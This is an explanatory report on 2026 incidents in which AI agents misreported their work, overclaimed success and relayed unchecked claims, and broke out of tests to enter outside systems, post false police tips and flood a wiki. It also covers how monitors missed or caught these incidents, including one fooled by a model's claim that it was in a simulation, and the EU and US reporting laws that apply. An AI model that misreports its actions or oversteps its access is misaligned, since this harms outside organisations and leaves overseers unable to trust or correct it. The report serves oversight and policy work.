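Agents' reports leave out most of what the agents do. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with their logs in 5,115 sessions and found that, on average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions in its session. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. An action's absence from a report is therefore almost no evidence that the agent didn't take it. These omissions don't show that the agents were dishonest, since a summary has to leave things out.

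Reports from sessions that needed human correction were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete than other reports, so an unusually thin report isn't a useful warning sign either.

AI agents sometimes give false accounts of what they did. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected 679 user reports of this. In one, an agent reported a job as finished when it had failed to update one of 15 files. The reports are complaints from users who noticed a problem, so they can't show how often it happens.

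*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour were inaccurate self-reports. It also cites experiments in which agents given impossible tasks, with broken tools or missing files, would hide the obstacle and report success. The experiments are more worrying for emergency interventions, because an agent that has failed to contain an attack is in a similar position.

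The problem can spread between agents. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Anthropic acknowledged that its Opus 5 model could pass on claims from subordinate agents without checking them. If the wholesaler's security agent reports that the backup is intact, it may only be repeating what the recovery agent told it, in which case their agreement is not independent evidence.

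An investigator should compare each claim with a record that the agent could not write or edit:

| Agent's account | Independent record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| "I isolated FS-04" | The switch isolated FS-04 at 03:12:11 | Confirmed |
| "No other servers were affected" | The switch also isolated FS-05 | False |
| "I confirmed that the backup is intact" | The backup company has no record of a query | Unsupported; ask whether its log is complete |
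| No mention of a password change | The backup account's password changed at 03:13 | Omitted; find out who changed it |

For the last row, the investigator has to start with the records and check the account against them, since reading the account alone would not raise the question. This evidence comes mostly from coding work, and agents that make emergency interventions may report more or less accurately than coding agents do. Either way, the comparison takes little work, because an intervention usually involves far fewer actions than a long coding session.

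The operator should keep the agent's original account even if it proves wrong. If an engineer left FS-05 disconnected until morning because the agent had reported that no other server was affected, the false report is one of the causes of the harm.

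## Detecting unplanned actions and telling those affected

People can preserve and check the evidence of an action only after someone has noticed it. When an AI agent enters another organisation's computer system, that organisation may see nothing unusual, while the developer has a full record that no one has read. Several such cases came to light in 2026, and in most of them the affected organisation heard weeks or months late, either because nobody had noticed the action or because the developer investigated before telling them. In one case, the developer's message went to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

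### The Medicare statistics portal

On 19 June 2026, between about 4 and 5 a.m. in Canberra (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered an Australian government portal without permission. The portal published statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

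| From | To | Delay | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June: the agent enters the portal | 12 August: OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 days | Nobody noticed the act until a later review |
| 12 August | 10 September, 02:42: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 29 days | OpenAI was checking the facts |
| 10 September, 02:42 | 11 September, 14:12: staff find the email | About 36 hours | The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day |
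| 11 September | About 19 September: the prime minister's office hears | About 8 days | Staff had to confirm the weakness and pass the news up |

The first two figures are uncertain because OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August but may have found it earlier. If it did, the act went unnoticed for fewer than 54 days, and OpenAI took more than 29 days to tell anyone outside the company.

OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It did have facts to check, since its review covered billions of agent runs and its models had also visited other Australian public-sector sites. Information Age reports that the government later concluded three of those visits were "entirely normal". But during those 29 days, OpenAI knew about a weakness in a government server while the people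 who could fix it were unaware of it.

Even after the checking, the message was unclear. National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access* reports that Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, said OpenAI had shared details of a vulnerability. Officials did not clearly understand what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, 12 days after the email.

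The government was also slow, though much less so than OpenAI. Services Australia began testing the reported weakness on Monday 14 September, confirmed it the next day and told the national cyber security centre. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* adds that the agency contacted Gallagher that week and that the prime minister's office heard at the weekend. By then 92 days had passed since the intrusion, 83 of them before OpenAI sent anything.

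Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long" to notify the government and had used an unacceptable channel. The government set up a taskforce, began a forensic investigation and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. It also closed the portal, moved the data to a more secure system and asked why its own security agencies had detected nothing. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the impact as "relatively minor", and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its models reached patient records. Much of the government's anger was therefore about how OpenAI had notified it rather than about the damage.

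### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information about a case and claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description. None of this was true, and the page described no suspect. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

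Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. It therefore took 72 days to notice the submission and nine to report it. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The 81-day total is close to the 83 days OpenAI took to email Services Australia, but the remedies differ. Anthropic was unaware of the submission for most of its delay, so faster reporting could have saved at most nine days.

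The police were unlikely to find the tip on their own. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the tip had gone to spam, and that police found it in the site's records only after Anthropic told them about it. The spam folder kept a false lead away from detectives, but it also removed the best chance that someone would read the tip and wonder who had sent it.

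Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic told the police what had caused the submission, that it had ended the automated test and that it had added a further check for future tests. Anthropic and the police met on 8 October. The next day, Anthropic contacted the White House's AI unit and published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that Trump administration officials responded the same day by saying that AI companies must now notify affected parties. Their statement does not settle whether any statute already required such notices.

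### How the cases came to light

The other well-documented cases began in cybersecurity tests, in which a developer asks a model to break into practice systems to measure its ability. Some models reached real systems instead.

| Case | Act | Developer knew | Affected party heard | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | By 21 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, three test incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July (two of three organisations) | 30 July |
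| Anthropic, fourth test incident | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July | No published date | 18 September |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic, Philadelphia tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

Only the intrusion into the AI startup Hugging Face came to light within days. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the company traced the activity to its own agents the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

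OpenAI's public statement then helped to uncover other cases. After reading it, Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July. It found three incidents within a day and told Irregular, the firm that had built the tests, on 27 July. Irregular had not known that its practice systems were connected to the internet. Before the end of the month, it notified the other developers whose models it had tested, including Google. OpenAI also began its own search after the Hugging Face intrusion and found the Medicare incident. One developer's disclosure therefore did more to detect old incidents than the affected organisations' own security. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two organisations Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing.

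Google publicly confirmed its incidents only after a Wall Street Journal report, about seven weeks after hearing of them. The company's reason, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), was that its safety checks had worked as intended because the model stopped by itself each time. This is a fair argument about how alarming the model's behaviour was, but it would be a poor reason not to tell the three companies, since each had a system to secure whether or not the model stopped. A Google executive quoted in The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* said Google had made sure that the companies knew. Irregular also said that the affected organisations had been told, in a statement carried by TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*.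 Neither statement gives a date or makes clear which firm told them. When a contractor runs the test, the contract should specify in advance which firm will tell those affected.

Outsiders sometimes find an unplanned action first. In early September a group of researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged not disclosing the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. The researchers could reconstruct the posts because the wiki kept a public edit history, which a private server does not have.

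These cases all come from a few developers who searched their records or were exposed by someone else, and most happened during tests or internal research. They can't show how often agents act this way, or whether a company with nothing to disclose has safer models or hasn't looked. They are also weak evidence about agents run by a bank or a hospital, whose logs the model's developer may never see. They can't show that faster notice reduces harm either, because the known harm was mostly small and nobody can observe what an earlier warning would have changed.

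### Live alerts or later review

According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), before July Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most tests it reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Sampling is likely to miss rare events. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July involved six of 141,006 test runs (about one in 23,500). A random 1% sample of those runs would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six.

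Searching all of an AI system's records is possible, but it can still miss incidents. Anthropic's first search used an AI agent to look through runs that could have had internet access, and it missed a group of relevant records, including those of the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. Automatic checks for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million (about 2%), which Claude reviewed. The second search found the same four incidents, and Anthropic reports no others of similar severity. By then, the January intrusion had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

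A live monitor can stop an action rather than detect it afterwards. Anthropic has since installed one that blocks a suspicious step before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but they were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident.

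A monitor, like an investigator, should judge an agent by what it did and which systems it reached. When Anthropic tried its new after-the-fact monitors on the July cases, they missed the one in which Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 outside computers then ran. The model had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and the monitor, which relied on that reasoning, accepted the claim. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour in the same tests.

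A monitor built to catch break-ins would probably have missed the Philadelphia tip, which was only a message typed into a public form. A simpler rule would have stopped it by holding anything an agent tries to submit to an outside organisation until a person or a separate check approves it. That rule would be too slow for an agent that has to call for help in an emergency, but that is no reason to leave it out of a test on random web pages.

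A quick review shortly after the act falls between the two. AiNews describes an OpenAI system that examines the work of internal coding agents and flags problems within 30 minutes. The system found every incident that staff had reported, and others that they had missed. A 30-minute delay is too long to prevent a brief intrusion, but for the Medicare portal it would have replaced a delay of up to 54 days.

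An alert also has to reach someone who understands it. In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The people who led the response to a related outage in early July did not know how significant the agent's behavior was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good rule because it makes staff pause when they are uncertain.

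### An early notice or a verified account

A developer that suspects an intrusion can warn the affected organisation at once or wait until it is sure. Waiting reduces the risk of a false alarm, which can take up days of the recipient's time, and a search that flags 9.2 million records will produce many unfounded suspicions. A hasty account may also be wrong.

Anthropic's July disclosure shows that acting quickly gets notices out early but can also produce an explanation that later has to be withdrawn. Anthropic found the three incidents on a Friday and sent its notices the following Monday. In its public account three days later, it attributed the intrusions mainly to operational mistakes, because the models had apparently believed that their targets were part of the exercise. It withdrew that explanation in September, after concluding that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating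 the internet as simulated. It said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had said it believed.

The correction concerned why the models acted. On the first day, the affected organisations needed to know only that an intrusion had happened, when it took place and what it had reached. A developer can usually confirm quickly that its own system acted, whose system it entered, and that nobody had given permission. It should then send the first notice and leave the explanation of why its system acted to the follow-up report. Nuclear plant operators already do this when they report plant behaviour they do not yet understand.

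The published record does not show when OpenAI established those three facts. If it had them by 12 August, it could have followed this approach and written to Services Australia soon afterwards. Even with a week for checks, it would have sent the email by 19 August, 22 days earlier than it did.

### A public inbox or a named contact

OpenAI sent its email to an address that Services Australia provides for members of the public to report security problems. There is a case for that choice, because the address was the published route, specialists monitored it, and it did not depend on one official being at work. The email was sent mid-morning in California but arrived at 02:42 in Canberra, when few officials there would have answered a telephone.

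The inbox added about 36 hours, far less than either of OpenAI's own delays. Using it also created a less visible problem, because such an inbox normally receives tips about weaknesses that might let someone in. Staff test each tip and fix whatever they confirm. When a message says that an outside company's agent has already been inside, somebody must also preserve evidence, look for stolen data and tell senior officials. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia at first handled it as one.

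The safest course is for a developer to send the written notice to the organisation's published address and telephone its security head or duty officer. If a government system is involved, the developer can also copy in the national cyber security agency. If nobody confirms receipt within a few hours, someone should call again. Anthropic's search shows why a fallback is necessary. By 30 July, the company had still not reached one of the three organisations whose systems its models had entered.

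Working out whom to tell can also be hard. The 15 computers that ran Mythos 5's package had installed it from a public software library, and one belonged to a security company that the model had no information about. Anthropic also notified the library's operators and gave them the technical details. In such a case, the operators may be the only people with a record of who downloaded the package.

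### What a usable first notice contains

ABC News in Australia obtained OpenAI's email, and Information Age quotes its main passages. Those passages are better on some points than one might expect from the government's anger.

| What the recipient needs | What the quoted passages provide |
|---|---|
| A plain statement that the sender's AI system entered the recipient's system without permission | Partly: "An OpenAI model identified a way" to control the server |
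| The date, time and time zone of the act | Nothing |
| What the agent read, changed or left behind | Yes: it read parts of internal files and settings, listed files and created a small test file |
| What it did not reach, and how the sender knows | Partly: a review found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials |
| Whether the access has ended | Yes: the review found no sign of continuing access |
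| What to do immediately | Nothing |
| Evidence, and a person to call | Partly: an offer of a briefing and "supporting evidence", but no name |
| When the next update will come | Nothing |

News reports have placed the intrusion on 18 June, 19 June and 18 July. The first two dates refer to the same moment in different time zones, and the third appears to be a mistake. An engineer who searched the server's logs for July would have found nothing and might have concluded that the warning was false.

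The recipient also needs a way to tell that the notice is genuine, because an unexpected email about a break-in looks much like a fraud. If OpenAI had given the test file's name and the time the agent created it, Services Australia could easily have checked the notice by looking for the file on its own server. The sender should leave the method of entry out of a message to a shared inbox, where many people may read it, and send it to the security team by a private channel.

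A better notice need not have been longer. The following version is hypothetical:

> **Subject: Our AI agent entered your Medicare statistics server without permission**
>
> Between 04:00 and 05:00 AEST on 19 June 2026, an AI agent run by OpenAI entered the server behind your Medicare statistics portal. Neither you nor we had authorised this. The agent read parts of internal files and settings, listed files and created a test file named [name] at [time]. We have found no evidence that it reached patient records, personal information or passwords, or that it still has access. The weakness it used may still be open, so we ask you to restrict access to the portal now and keep all server logs from 18 June onwards. [Name], who leads our investigation, is available at any hour on [number], which you can verify through our main switchboard. We will send you the agent's log through a secure channel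 today and a further update by 17:00 AEST tomorrow.

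## Working out whether a report is owed, to whom and by when

OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal went to the agency whose server its agent had entered. Whether a company must also report such an act to a regulator is a separate matter, and the answer differs from one AI law to the next. Under any of them, a company can work it out with four questions:

1. Does the law cover this system or company?
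2. Does the event meet the law's definition?
3. When did the clock start?
4. Who receives the report?

For most events, the first or second question will show that no report is owed. Even so, the company should start by recording when anyone first learned of the event, because a two-day deadline can pass while lawyers are still discussing the definition.

### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, the provider of a multi-purpose agent must exclude high-risk uses consistently in its documentation, marketing and contracts to keep the agent out of the high-risk class. A ban on recruitment uses in the terms of service is not enough if an advertisement shows an office agent ranking job applicants. Article 73 does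 not cover AI in cars and aircraft, such as driverless taxis and emergency landing systems, because the EU regulates those products separately.

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four harms. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how to read each:

| Harm listed in the Act | Reading in the draft guidance |
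|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to health | Includes a hospital stay, lasting impairment and serious psychological illness |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | For example, physical infrastructure that needs rebuilding, or essential records that nobody can restore |
| Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Only significant interference on a large scale, such as recruitment software that excludes people by ethnicity |
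| Serious harm to property or the environment | For property, damage that leaves it unusable for its purpose and exceeds 5% of the purchase price |

The word "indirectly" makes the definition much broader. If a system misreads a scan, a doctor relies on the result and the patient suffers serious harm, the provider has to report the incident.

Under Article 73, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider must report immediately once it has established a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, a suspected link is enough. The report is due at the latest within 15 days in general, 10 days for a death, and two days for critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests across several member states, and the draft guidance applies the two-day limit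 only if the breach is also a serious incident.

These limits run from the day when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. This may mean that the time can start running before the provider hears of the incident. The draft guidance gives operators 24 hours to tell the provider, and an operator that gets no answer within another 24 hours takes over the provider's duties. A provider should count from the day the operator discovers the incident, and its contracts should require operators to call it that same day.

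A provider can submit an incomplete first report if a complete one follows, so not knowing the cause doesn't justify missing the deadline. Likewise, under the draft guidance, a provider that cannot tell after two days whether an infrastructure disruption is irreversible should file anyway.

The two-day limit for infrastructure may rarely apply in practice. Where a provider already has an equivalent reporting duty under other EU law, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights, and the draft guidance applies this exception to AI used in energy, water and road traffic. Disruptions in those sectors fall under other laws, such as the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, which requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.

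The report normally goes to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident happened. Under the 2026 amendments, it goes instead to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, if the same company or group built both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For example, OpenAI would report to the AI Office if it sold a recruitment agent built on its own model, while a Belgian firm selling a similar agent built on OpenAI's model would report to a national authority. Reports about AI that manages critical infrastructure or assists courts, among other uses, still go to national authorities even if one company built both the system and the model.

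These interpretations are all based on draft guidance. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) page shows that the draft and a reporting form came out on 26 September 2025, almost two months after the Act's deadline for final guidance. Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

### Whether Article 73 applies yet

Article 73 seems to have no practical effect until the logging rules apply, in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the system. Formally, it has applied since 2 August 2026, because the European Union amendments postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III and Article 73 is in a later chapter. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk is in Section 1, so no system is covered until that rule applies.

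The operator's duty to alert the provider is in Article 26, which is in the postponed sections, so it starts on the same dates. The exceptions for older systems and public authorities are the same as for logging.

A cautious provider could still report voluntarily now, if it can find the right recipient. Forkast reports that in June 2026 only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities meant to oversee the Act.

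### General-purpose models

The rules for the models underneath these systems are already in force. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The 2026 amendments did not delay this duty (National Law Review). The AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, although providers of models released before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

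Article 55 gives no number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (European Commission, 2025), a voluntary code that companies can sign to help show that they comply, does set limits. It allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm or an infringement of fundamental rights. Fortune (2026) wrongly attributes the two-day and 15-day limits to Article 55. A company that has not signed the code still has to meet Article 55, and would struggle to explain why it took much longer to report than its competitors had promised.

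The code's reporting period starts when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which can be later than when it learns of the incident. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents a day after its security alert, so its five-day period ran from 20 July to 25 July. A suspected link is enough to start the period, so a company cannot wait for proof that its model was the cause.

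The first report under the code has to cover:

- when the incident began and ended
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved, and what material shows its involvement
- what the company has done or plans to do, and what it recommends to the authorities

The company can report the root cause and data on near misses later. If a required fact is missing, the company records that it is missing. Updates are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and the final report is due within 60 days of resolution. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* dates the matching form to 4 November 2025. Signatories must keep their documentation for at least five years. An operator's log may be kept for only six months, so a model developer should ask for a copy when it files the first report rather than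 the final one.

The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention serious cybersecurity breaches, the category most relevant to agents. The Commission's guidelines do include them, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that the guidelines are not binding. Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether OpenAI had any legal duty to report the Hugging Face intrusion, though it did report it. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the date on the European Commission's page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The later date is probably a mistake, but a provider should check for a newer version before relying on the text.

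### Models still in testing

Many of the 2026 incidents happened during tests, some with models that nobody outside the company could use. The Commission says the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The code uses similar words for incident reporting.

Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing. The Act is a product law, centred on when somebody places a product on the market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before then, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is not clear whether that exemption covers a laboratory test that accidentally reaches a stranger's server.

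The Commission's reading is stronger when a company tests a version of a model it already sells. The code generally counts all versions of a model together, including those with few or no safeguards, so a developer that switches off the safeguards for a test is still testing the same model. For an entirely new model, a company that has signed the code has at least promised to report, but one that has not signed could contest the duty in court, and the outcome would be uncertain.

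### The Commission's inquiries

On 31 July 2026, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents, according to The Financial Express. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq, one set covered safety and security. The Commission has not named the recipients, but a Commission vice-president reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. A second set, on training data and copyright, went to more than 30 companies.

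A request for information does not open formal proceedings, but a provider of a general-purpose model that ignores one, or answers misleadingly, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, require changes, and in serious cases restrict the model in the EU.

The Commission has also acknowledged that a report is missing. According to Soares, the Act required OpenAI to report an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library, but OpenAI did not do so. OpenAI did report the German wiki episode, but a Commission spokesman would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether the report met any deadline.

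Fischer and Presta report that by 30 November the AI Office had judged OpenAI's disclosure in the Hugging Face case insufficient and opened an investigation. They mention no fine or formal finding of a breach, so the case does not yet show how the AI Office will interpret "without undue delay".

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

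- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law sets this level at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property losses, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
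- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

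New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 and allow only 72 hours to report. Fischer and Presta describe the two laws' definitions as essentially the same as California's. The choice between "discovers" and "determines" could still decide whether the 72 hours start with the first alert or at the end of an investigation, so a developer should compare the enacted wording line by line and, to be safe, count from the first credible sign.

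The larger differences are between these laws and the European rules:

| Point of wording | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the harm | Direct or indirect | Direct or indirect; a reasonable suspicion is enough | Model or theft must cause or result in the harm |
| Injury to one person | Serious harm to health | Serious harm, mental or physical | Any bodily injury, but only after loss of control or interference with the weights |
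| Discrimination or other breach of rights | Yes, if serious | Yes | No |
| Break-in with no physical harm | Only if it causes another listed harm | Yes, if it is a "serious cybersecurity breach" | Only if the model also deceived its developer and catastrophic risk rose |

California's fourth category is the only one that does not require harm. An agent that hides its actions from a monitor comes closest to meeting it, but the developer, who is assessing its own product, must also conclude that catastrophic risk has materially risen. Fischer and Presta found that no breakout had clearly met California's definition.

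### Federal proposals and the White House Accord

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agent has broken into someone else's system. After the Hugging Face intrusion, members of Congress from both parties proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous models, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026). That power would be of little use without prompt information, so any version that reaches a vote also needs a reporting duty.

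The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Fischer and Presta describe it as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits. On 3 December, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. An audit commitment sets no deadline for telling a regulator or the affected organisation about an incident, though an auditor may well find one that nobody reported.

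### The deadlines in one table

| Law and event | What starts the clock | Latest report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73: serious incident | Provider or, where applicable, operator becomes aware of the incident | 15 days | National market surveillance authority, or AI Office |
| Article 73: death | As above | 10 days | As above |
| Article 73: critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | As above | 2 days | As above |
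| Article 55: serious incident | Not stated | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Code of Practice: critical infrastructure | Company becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days | As for Article 55 |
| Code of Practice: serious cybersecurity breach | As above | 5 days | As for Article 55 |
| Code of Practice: death | As above | 10 days | As for Article 55 |
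| Code of Practice: other serious harm, or infringement of fundamental rights | As above | 15 days | As for Article 55 |
| SB 53: critical safety incident | Developer discovers it | 15 days | California Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53: imminent risk of death or serious injury | Developer discovers the risk | 24 hours | Appropriate authority, such as the police |
| RAISE Act and SB 315, from 2027 | Check each act; discovery is the safe assumption | 72 hours | State body named in each act |

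The Article 73 rows apply only once a system counts as high-risk, in December 2027 at the earliest. Reports of robotaxi crashes follow the separate vehicle deadlines.

### A diverted ambulance

Suppose a Dutch software firm builds an ambulance-dispatching agent on an American company's frontier model. A regional ambulance service starts using it in January 2028. On Monday 7 February, the agent redirects an ambulance from one caller to another without waiting for a dispatcher, and the first caller dies. A supervisor notices the diversion that evening and tells the software firm on Tuesday.

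The system is covered, because dispatching emergency services is an Annex III use and the agent went into service after 2 December 2027. The event probably counts as an incident, because the draft guidance lists misclassifications as incidents, and the agent misclassified the first call when it wrongly ranked the caller as less urgent. The guidance also describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, so the firm could argue that there was no incident because the agent did exactly what its designers intended. Emergency interventions will often raise this argument, but it is weak here because of the misclassification. The firm should report the event and make its argument in the report.

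The 10 days end on Thursday 17 February if they run from the supervisor's discovery, or on Friday 18 February if they run from the firm's. The firm should treat the 17th as the limit. But it already suspects a link on Tuesday, so its duty to report "immediately" has begun by then. The report goes to the Dutch market surveillance authority.

The American company has a separate duty to report to the AI Office. If the software firm tells the company on Monday 14 February that the company's model was involved, the deadline under the code is Thursday 24 February. If the company had built the agent as well as the model, the AI Office would receive both reports.

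If the caller had died in Sacramento, SB 53 might not have required a report, because an agent with permission to redirect ambulances is not out of control when it redirects one. If the agent had overridden a dispatcher's lock, the developer would have to consider whether it had lost control of the model. If the agent was still handling calls, the danger to the next caller could trigger the 24-hour limit.

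### A break-in that does no damage

Suppose an AI developer is testing an unreleased agent on Tuesday 12 January 2027. The agent guesses a password, enters a Danish furniture maker's server, reads a list of product codes and leaves. It accesses no personal data and interrupts nothing. The developer finds the intrusion in its records on Monday 8 February.

| Law | Result |
|---|---|
| Article 73 | No report: the agent has no high-risk use, and the high-risk rules do not apply yet |
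| Article 55 and the Code of Practice | Uncertain: due by 13 February if this is a "serious cybersecurity breach" and the duty covers unreleased models |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | No report: the intrusion injured nobody, and the agent did not deceive its developer |
| NIS2 | No report: the intrusion could not severely disrupt an essential service |

The developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it owes no report to anyone. Under the code, a company has to report a "near miss", a serious incident that could have happened but did not, only as background to an actual serious incident. Criminal law does little to make up for this. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US computer-crime statute requires proof that somebody accessed a system intentionally, which is hard to show when an agent acted by itself.

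If the same agent had guessed a hospital's password and corrupted patient records that nobody could restore, the two-day limit for critical infrastructure could apply. The failure inside the developer's laboratory would be much the same in both cases, but the agent would have reached a different server.

The European and Californian duties in the table all require reports to a public authority. None requires the developer to tell the organisation whose system its agent entered, so the furniture maker may never find out.

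### The case for a wider trigger

If companies report only harmful break-ins, a regulator learns of a weak control only after someone has been hurt, even though earlier harmless break-ins may have exposed the same weakness. Under the present wording, the company that would have to report also makes the hardest judgements, such as whether a breach is "serious". When OpenAI confirmed the German wiki episode and promised a reporting framework, it argued that the industry lacked a clear standard for such cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* replies that OpenAI had signed a standard, the Code of Practice, but concedes that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not fit neatly into any of the code's categories.

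The objection to a wider trigger is that it would flood regulators. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the Commission defends the focus on serious incidents as a way to filter out reports that no authority needs to act on. Regulators also have limited capacity. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the AI Office needs more resources and technical expertise to use the powers it already has.

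The number of reports regulators receive would depend on what triggers the duty. Anthropic's search of its test records flagged millions of them but ended with four serious incidents. A duty to report every suspicion would have overwhelmed the AI Office, but only about four reports would have been required if the duty covered just confirmed entries into someone else's system. The total across every company that runs agents would be much higher, but these figures from one developer's tests suggest that regulators could handle reports of confirmed break-ins.

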